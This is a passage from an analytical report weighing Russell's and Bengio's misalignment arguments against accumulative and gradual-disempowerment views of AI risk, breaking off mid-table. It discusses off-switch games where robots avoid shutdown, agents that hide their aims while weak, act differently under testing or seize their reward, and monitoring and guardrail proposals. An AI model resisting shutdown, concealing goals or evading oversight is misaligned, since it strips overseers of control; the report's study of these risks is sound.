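That last calculation is a simple form of an objection that Ryan Carey published in 2018. He constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of human preferences removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Russell's design is meant to protect people from badly stated objectives, but it still depends on a good account of what people might want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) presents a later version of the game, in which the value of the action is first drawn at random from possibilities that both players know. A real developer would have to supply those possibilities and their probabilities.

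The protection also fades as the machine learns. The robot defers because the human has information it lacks, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that its incentive to defer falls to zero as its uncertainty does. They acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, study the question by itself and then decide. Russell could answer that a machine that has learned what people want no longer needs a switch, but that is reassuring only if people can tell such a machine from one that is confident and wrong.

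The game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about the action. Andrew Garber and colleagues, again including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown if it has information she lacks. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. This matters for agents that take thousands of steps over many hours, because the person who can shut them down will have seen almost none of those steps.

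A robot that is less sure than it should be also asks too often and gets less done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. Companies that sell agents therefore have a commercial reason to make them ask fewer questions. Developers do not train today's leading models on Russell's plan, so the game is better evidence about what a controllable machine would need than about how any existing one will behave.

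### Recommenders as misalignment already in use

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that misalignment has already happened on social media. Companies had their software maximise clicks, expecting it to learn what each user liked. But software can also get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software learned to push users towards extremes. He says it did this without any understanding of politics or people.

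The best-supported part of his claim is that clicks are a poor stand-in for what users want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which made readers feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the algorithm's selection of political posts.

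It is less clear that recommenders change people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Other researchers later objected that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the algorithm used for comparison may have been milder than usual. On YouTube, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people slanted or balanced recommendations in a series of experiments and found limited effects on their opinions.

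Two more recent experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show 1,256 people more or less content expressing partisan hostility over ten days of the 2024 campaign. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder with more of this content and warmer with less. This shows that the ranking of posts can affect hostility, though the experiment tested the researchers' ranking rather than X's own algorithm.

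Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested X's real algorithm in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), randomly assigning American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists whom they kept following afterwards. This weakens the Facebook result as evidence against Russell, since turning an algorithm off may not reveal the effects it has already had. However, the switch had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, and users moved in one political direction rather than towards both extremes.

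None of these experiments measured whether users became more predictable, which is the most distinctive part of Russell's claim. The mechanism also requires software that learns to maximise clicks over the long run, because changing a person over several months does nothing for a program that only predicts the next click. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), again with Russell, showed in a simulation that software trained for long-run clicks would manipulate users' preferences. Real people may not respond as the simulated users did, and outsiders cannot inspect how the platforms trained their systems.

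A sceptic can also argue that a recommender maximising engagement may be doing what the company wants, because engagement brings in advertising revenue. It would then be misaligned only in the wider sense, with its users. Facebook's history is more ambiguous. In 2018 it changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", but staff warned that the change rewarded outrage, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. The proxy missed the company's stated aim, and managers were slow to act on what they learned. Russell's example is good evidence that a crude objective can do harm on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that the software changed its users to make them easier to predict.

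### Russell's demands in 2026

Russell therefore concludes that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. At a conference in Singapore in May 2026, he said that medicine, aviation and nuclear power already work this way, with "the onus on the developer". Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports his prediction that after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, people would demand a complete shutdown and the industry would lose its investment.

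In September, shortly after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry pace its progress, Russell said that this would not solve the problem. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a company could pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties, and he thought Amodei was really asking for this too. He also compared people trying to picture losing control of AI to chimpanzees trying to picture nuclear weapons.

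The comparison with aircraft has a weakness, because engineers already know how to test a wing and regulators know roughly what a safe aircraft is. At the Singapore conference, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution called the evidence from current AI testing thin and warned that agents may behave differently when they know they are being tested. If nobody can yet produce the proof Russell demands, his rule would keep the most capable new systems off the market until somebody can. He seems willing to accept that, and his rule is far more restrictive than the incident reporting and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

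He also wants a reliable way to stop agents that are already running. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he said that nobody can simply pull the plug on a clever system. He proposed a cryptographic stop code that the system could not break, disable or escape by copying itself. Users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download, and for these he thought the only solution was for manufacturers to build permanent locks into the chips.

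Russell's sense of urgency has grown, and in November he expected artificial general intelligence in one to four years, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. To illustrate the off-switch argument, he described a scenario in which AI systems shut down American air traffic control for weeks and then take over the internet to prevent people from turning them off. People could stop them only by shutting down the internet, which would cause food riots and perhaps millions of deaths. He was not reporting evidence that a system could do this.

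### Bengio's path to the same conclusion

Bengio came to these worries later than Russell. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that ChatGPT made him realise progress was much faster than he had thought. In two blog posts in May 2023, he set out the view he has developed since. One explained how a "rogue AI" might arise if somebody built a superhuman system with its own goals. The other proposed AI that works like an idealised scientist, explaining the world without acting in it.

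Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the danger comes from combining great ability with agency. In their account, a system has more agency the more intelligent it is, the more strongly it pursues goals and the more it is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has little agency because they cannot act on the world.

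Current training could produce dangerous goals in two ways. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for results, and a system that maximises reward may exploit it, as the racing agent did. In the extreme case, the system could seize control of its reward, and would then have to stop people from taking that control back.

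From there the argument resembles Russell's, with more attention to concealment. An agent that needs to keep running has a reason to avoid shutdown, which it could do most reliably if it no longer depended on people. While it is weaker than people, its best strategy is to behave well and hide its aims, so good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of good aims. Researchers have since observed some deceptive behaviour in experiments with existing models.

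This step makes the theory hard to refute, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may be waiting for a better time to act. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by convincing a model in an isolated environment that developers are about to replace it, then watching what it does. A model that was secretly scheming would have a reason to act early. Bengio and colleagues add that such experiments would need extreme care. A capable model might also recognise the trick.

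Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements last where each side needs the other or can hurt it, in reply to people who hope that humans and machines could strike a bargain. They compare superhuman agents to an invasive species, which displaces native species without malice. Companies and countries nevertheless keep building more autonomous systems, because whoever holds back may lose money or military advantage. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution.

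### Severity against probability

The claim that misalignment is the greater danger depends on how one combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that it could cause human extinction and that nobody has shown it to be impossible. They therefore apply the precautionary principle, under which people should not run an experiment that might end in catastrophe until they have studied the risk properly.

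They also cite Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median answer was about 5 per cent. These researchers know how to build AI, but nobody has a record of successfully forecasting events like this, so the survey is mainly evidence that the worry is common in the field.

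The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle because every choice carries risks, including the choice to wait. Delaying AI, for example, could delay a cure for some disease. Bengio answers that we can get much of AI's benefit without the part that makes it dangerous. If he is right, caution sacrifices little. His case for prioritizing misalignment therefore depends heavily on whether his alternative works.

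Another reason to put misalignment first is that institutions can learn only from mistakes they survive. Australia could still hold a royal commission into Robodebt and compensate the victims, however late, but neither would be possible after a permanent loss of control over AI. The argument doesn't require a precise probability, only a real chance that the first serious failure would be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they expect smaller failures to give warning. Bengio would answer that agents that learn to conceal their actions will give fewer warnings.

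### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. It would help researchers form hypotheses and would check the actions that other AI agents propose. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use it to work out how to build even more capable systems safely.

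Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch on a hospital's network. Scientist AI first estimates the probability that the patch will cause an outage. If the hospital has set a limit of 0.1% and the estimate is 3%, a separate piece of code blocks the installation. People choose the limit and can read the code, but the estimate comes from Scientist AI, so the safeguard can fail if that estimate is deceptive.

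In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a method for getting honest estimates from an AI, which begins with relabeling the training data. An ordinary language model trained on a forum post that reads "nobody should ever switch off an AI" learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead receive the statement that a certain user wrote those words on a certain date, and would have to explain why the user wrote them. One candidate explanation is always that the claim is true. By explaining statements this way, it would learn to distinguish what people say from what is true. The training data can state measurements, proofs and computed results directly as facts.

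The second part is a rule the authors call consequence invariance. The rule lets training reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The system may predict that an announcement will cause a bank run, but training must not favor any version of the system because its announcements led to results that somebody liked. Without such feedback, they argue, nothing in training pushes the system to steer events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which learn to flatter people because developers train them to please.

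The mathematics then asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues compare predictors that fit the data equally well. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group before training favours any of them, and let C be the largest factor by which training could raise that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To use invented figures, if one predictor in a million is dangerous (R) and training raises that share at most a hundredfold (C), the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. The authors think R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, such as repeatedly certifying an agent's steps as safe while it prepared an attack. Random errors would almost never fit together that way. They think C is small because nothing in training would select for such a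 pattern.

The inequality holds, but its usefulness depends on the sizes of C and R, which nobody has measured for a real system. If training had some unnoticed tendency to favour dangerous predictors, C could be large and the bound would guarantee nothing. The paper presents a small C as plausible under its conditions but does not claim to have proved it for an actual training run. It also defines honesty relative to the data, so an honest predictor will underestimate a hazard if the data contain too little about it.

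### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million.

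The Canadian and German contribution is large for safety research but small compared with what the industry spends. The investor Rajan Anandan, who interviewed Russell in November, put the industry's investment at a trillion dollars a year. At that rate, the industry invests as much as the whole contribution in about two hours.

The technical work is still mainly theory. The safety case of July 2026 states what relabelling the data must achieve and proposes experiments to test its assumptions, but it gives no finished procedure for the relabelling. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

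Bengio sounds more confident. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that building honesty into AI would also make it safe, and that this requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. But those changes would take a lot of work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that in the long-term plan, developers would train the main components from scratch and abandon the usual method for building language models. Companies that have spent billions on that method would need a strong reason to switch.

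### Objections to Scientist AI

Critics first question whether a machine that only answers questions is safe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that such a system, if it interacts with a lasting world, is still an agent whose actions are text. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone asking how to cure cancer, where the truthful answer includes building an agent to do it. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what had happened. They would use guardrails, security and law to prevent this, so their design still needs the institutions whose failures are described earlier in this report.

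Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails, but if the system predicts that the bank is sound, it survives. Both predictions would be accurate, so the choice between them has to be made on some other basis, and whatever makes it has real power over the bank. Bengio and colleagues propose that the separate, readable code choose the answer by published criteria or withhold it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the system report a set of answers rather than one. Both proposals take the choice away from the predictor, as the design intends, but somebody still has to make it.

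A more basic doubt is whether goals might appear anyway. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 paper, thinks that a sufficiently powerful predictor would form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of lasting goals could arise wherever its picture of the world is wrong. The 2026 safety case replies that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the system's explanations or in a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. But it acknowledges that the network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words, and that the problem of uncovering them is not fully solved.

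The economic objection seems to me the hardest for the plan to overcome.

Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise, because waiting for a human to carry out each step is slow and an agent can choose what to look up or test next. The LessWrong essay makes the same point about science, where the researcher has to decide which experiment to run. If customers want agents, a safe predictor does not remove the unsafe systems from the market, so it helps only if the developers of those systems use it as a guardrail.

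Scientist AI would not have to win that competition if it were used as a guardrail. But OpenAI left its agents unattended for days in 2026, even though no new theory was needed to see that this was a mistake, and a company that neglects ordinary monitoring may neglect a guardrail too. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer in a larger system, with independent checks in case its predictions are wrong.

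### What Russell and Bengio say about present harms

Russell and Bengio also take seriously the harm AI is already doing to people. Russell devotes a chapter of *Human Compatible* to misuses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he has campaigned against such weapons for years. In the interview with ERR, he criticised chatbots that tell users what they want to hear even when it is false, and said that the use of AI in classrooms often amounts to criminal negligence because children lose the ability to think for themselves. His remedy for the flattery is the same one he offers for superhuman machines. He argues that a chatbot should never be completely certain of its goal, and should consider the interests of humanity as a whole, not just those of its user.

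Bengio helped lead work on the 2018 Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which dealt with privacy, fairness and democratic participation. When he proposed AI scientists in May 2023, he also called for faster regulation to reduce discrimination, bias and disinformation. He answered his critics in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Some had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew attention away from human rights. He replied that a democracy has to discuss many problems, and that nobody would ask people to stop talking about climate change so that child labour got more attention. He thought the request would be reasonable only if the critics could show that the catastrophic scenarios were impossible.

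That is a good answer to a demand for silence, but it does not help a minister who can draft only one bill, or a foundation that can give only one grant, decide what to do first.

Russell and Bengio came closer to an answer in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they published in *Science* in May 2024 with 23 other authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman. They warn that AI could worsen social injustice, enable mass surveillance and crime, and escape human control. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and make developers show that their most powerful systems are safe.

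Several of these measures would have helped in cases that don't involve superhuman machines. Services Australia would have learned of the Medicare break-in sooner if incident reporting had been mandatory. Liability for foreseeable harm would help some of the families now suing chatbot companies. But the paper aims its strictest rules at the developers of the most capable models, so those rules would barely affect a welfare department that estimates fortnightly income by dividing yearly income by 26.

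The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, has the widest scope of this work. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. It covers loss of control alongside fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, unreliable systems and AI's effects on jobs. Under risks to human autonomy, it discusses automation bias and a study in which doctors became about six percentage points less likely to find precancerous growths without AI after some months of working with it.

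The report separates what people have documented from what experts dispute. It describes deep disagreement about the likelihood of loss of control, so it is hard to cite in support of the claim that misalignment is the greater danger, even though its chair believes that claim. The 2025 edition had separate chapters on bias, privacy and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which leaves much less room for present harms such as false matches, rejected job applications and wrongful debts.

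## The view that present failures can add up to catastrophe

Another group of researchers thinks that bias, privacy and market concentration may have a lot to do with catastrophe. If they had little to do with it, a report on frontier dangers could reasonably leave them out. In these researchers' view, unrepaired harms weaken a society's ability to cope until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. This could happen without any superintelligent machine. If they are right, people who fix a benefits system or a social media feed also reduce the risk of catastrophe, if only slightly.

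### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the usual "decisive" account, a very advanced AI system causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as in the paper clip story. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are negligible individually but together can change the climate irreversibly.

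In the decisive case, a single system spreads through the whole economy. The accumulative case involves many ordinary AI systems, each damaging one part of society, such as the labour market or the press. The damage spreads because these parts depend on one another, much as the load from a failed power station can shift to others and overload them. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects society to become more fragile overall.

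She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, AI-made fakes have polluted the news so badly that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals can use millions of poorly protected household devices to attack power grids and communication networks. People censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

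Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious in the turmoil. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

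The scenario is coherent, but its trigger is too large to illustrate Kasirzadeh's argument that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. An attack that blacks out three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated harms and how much from the attack.

### Current AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests, more modestly, that existing AI is a risk factor for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and misaligned AI. An existential risk factor may not threaten humanity by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear weapons or invent something worse.

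One of their pathways runs from social media to a pandemic, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

1. Platforms rank posts to maximise engagement, which promotes angry and emotional material. The study of Twitter's algorithm described earlier found this effect.
2. Users become more hostile to each other and believe more falsehoods. The social media experiments already described gave mixed results on hostility and opinions.
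3. Misinformed and divided people lose trust in public institutions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for this link but do not measure it.
4. People who distrust the authorities refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine. Anti-vaccine conspiracy theories did spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic.
5. In a far deadlier pandemic, enough people refuse to turn a disaster into an existential catastrophe. Nobody has observed this.

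Some invented figures show how a risk factor works, though the result depends entirely on them. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of such a pandemic in the next 50 years, and the response fails catastrophically 10 per cent of the time if people trust their institutions and 15 per cent if they don't. Lost trust then raises the total risk from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. If recommender systems caused a fifth of the lost trust, they added about 0.02 percentage points. That is a tiny change, but it would matter a great deal if the outcome were extinction.

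Another of their pathways leads more directly to the danger that worries Russell and Bengio. Countries or companies racing each other have a reason to cut corners on safety, and if they still do so when they build a very capable system, they may lose control of it. The incidents of 2026 support part of this, because OpenAI did neglect to monitor its agents, but they do not prove that competition was the reason.

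Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could also help people deal with pandemics and other threats, and they do not try to estimate the net effect. Their pathways show how current AI could raise existential risk, but not that it does so overall.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which nothing has to collapse. It starts with why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that institutions' need for people matters more. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so a company has to employ some people and please others to make money. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator a reason to educate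 the population and avoid provoking it too far.

If AI did most of the work that citizens now do, governments would no longer need to rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and pay less attention to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and could also use AI to replace the police and soldiers who might refuse its orders. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so the outcome isn't inevitable, although Norwegians also continue to work and pay taxes.

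They apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and pass on ideas among themselves, a belief could survive however much it harmed people.

Competition can bring this about without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster competitor, and a country that does the same falls behind its rivals. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

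*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part as a short chain in which widespread use of capable AI displaces workers, who then cannot pay for basic needs. It places much of the remedy at the end of this chain, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on the state for this, because citizens who live on government payments depend on the government economically and have lost their own economic leverage over it.

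Kulveit and colleagues call these institutions misaligned, extending the word from machines to whole societies. The outcome they describe could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Russell's and Bengio's technical remedies would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Robodebt is a partial test of their theory. Its victims had little economic power over the government that paid their benefits, which may help explain why the scheme lasted for years. But a court ruled it unlawful and the government repaid the money. Rich countries also support pensioners and severely disabled people whose labour they do not need. Laws and elections can evidently protect people without economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the judges, journalists and voters who protected them were themselves people the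 state needed, and that no society has yet tried to do without such people.

### Cause, early example and practice

People who say present harms are connected to catastrophe may mean that the harms will help cause it, that they are early examples of it, or that dealing with them is good practice for preventing it. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

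To show that present harms cause catastrophe, researchers would need evidence for every link in the causal chain, and evidence that the harms build up faster than society repairs them. They could test one of these links by comparing people who received false debt notices from Robodebt with similar people who did not, to see which group was later more willing to follow public health advice.

A present failure can be an early example of a larger problem without contributing to it, and fixing the failure may leave the larger problem untouched. Robodebt could be a small version of the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear, one that acts on its citizens with hardly any human involvement. The evidence would have to show that the same mechanism operates in both cases and that it will grow as AI takes over more work. Robodebt fits only in part, because ministers and officials chose the scheme and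 it did not emerge from competition between machines. Whether today's misbehaving agents share technical faults with the systems Russell and Bengio fear is a separate question.

The practical claim is that institutions which learn to handle present harms will be better prepared for worse ones. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development, along with bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The best evidence for the practical claim would be organisations that dealt with one kind of failure and then did better with a different, larger one.

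Australia's record is mixed. Staff at Services Australia, the renamed department that ran Robodebt, did not promptly notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in. The Royal Commission had reported three years earlier, but its lessons about unlawful debts did not help them do so. But the break-in led the government to promise mandatory incident reporting, which could also apply to a much more dangerous agent. Practice seems most useful when it produces a rule or an organisation that fits the next case. A regulator that has spent years on biased credit scores may still know little about containing an agent that hides its aims.

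The practice claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can study how institutions learn without predicting whether civilisation will collapse. The causal claim would matter most if true, but it currently has the least evidence.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The most detailed recent figures come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks described in published work. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

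The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

If governments and companies carried on as before, the average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Misalignment fell by about eight points to 9 per cent, and all 24 risks stayed at or above 5 per cent. Environmental damage, inequality and concentrated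 power fit Kasirzadeh's account better than Bostrom's.

The survey does not test the accumulative hypothesis, however. The experts judged each risk separately, and nobody asked them whether small harms would combine into a larger one. Five years is also a short time for the slow decline that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe.

The threshold for catastrophe is far below the level of an existential catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 per cent of annual world output. In forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

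Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and some risks had as few as 34 raters. The description of the safeguards was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined different policies.

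Combining the 18 figures would be a mistake because the risks overlap. A single attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues did not estimate a combined probability. The exact ranking is also uncertain, since the average severity scores of the top five differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The survey is better evidence that specialists worry about many AI risks than that any particular one has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

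### Long chains, recovery and the word "existential"

Critics can object that a long chain of plausible steps is usually improbable. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 3 per cent chance of happening. Supporters can answer that there are many such chains. With ten independent ones, the chance that at least one is completed is 27 per cent. Real chains are not independent, though, because many of them include a loss of trust. Nobody knows the odds of each step, either.

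Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations, and she admits that nobody can yet calculate how the smaller risks combine. This is a good argument for research, but it does not show that the risk is large. Bengio and colleagues cannot reliably quantify the risk of loss of control either, so the lack of figures is no reason to prefer the decisive account.

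A stronger objection is that societies fight back and recover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for protection from AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

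This is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does describe protests and resistance to surveillance, but in her account they lead to more surveillance and more disorder. Jedlička is right that this is only one possibility, but the Luddites' example offers little comfort, because their resistance didn't get rid of the looms. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the future peaceful, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause serious upheaval before such AI arrives.

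Kasirzadeh answers the point about recovery by saying that earlier collapses were regional, while today's economies are so connected that a crisis in one place spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the world also recovered from COVID-19, so the example shows how quickly harm can spread but not that it would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that oppressive systems in the past still needed people, who could withdraw their labour or rebel, and that a system that failed to keep them alive eventually collapsed. If AI removed that need, past recoveries would be a poor guide. This argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere, including in the army and the police, which would require much more capable systems than the ones behind most present harms.

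The last complaint is that these writers stretch the word "existential". Under the definition used here, a collapse or a dictatorship can be existential even if humanity survives, but only if the loss is permanent and drastic. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario ends with the possibility of irreversible collapse, but she does not explain why survivors could not rebuild over several centuries. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder version of disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct its own future. Someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort might not call that existential.

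A government can justify repairing a benefits system without calling its failures an existential risk. The definition matters more to a foundation that reserves part of its budget for existential risks, because it determines whether a project on welfare errors or disinformation is eligible for that money.

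## Does concern about the long term draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument assumes that money for long-term risks often comes from work on present harms. Suppose a foundation sets up a fund for existential risks. The money might come from its work on errors in automated welfare decisions, from its work on malaria, or from a donor who would otherwise have kept it. The fund reduces help for victims of AI systems only in the first case.

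*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) restates the argument, claiming that when public debate turns on whether a future system might escape human control, questions about data ownership, the use of resources and the concentration of power are "systematically pushed to the side". Writers who argue this way rarely specify whether present harms lose the public's concern, researchers' work, donors' money or legislators' time, and any of these could shift without the others.

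Concern about the long term draws attention from present harms only if talk of catastrophe causes the loss of attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) discuss the claim that such talk has increased hype and investment in AI. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its success attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. They add that more investment would not necessarily leave less effort for addressing present harms.

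### Public concern

The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

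Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
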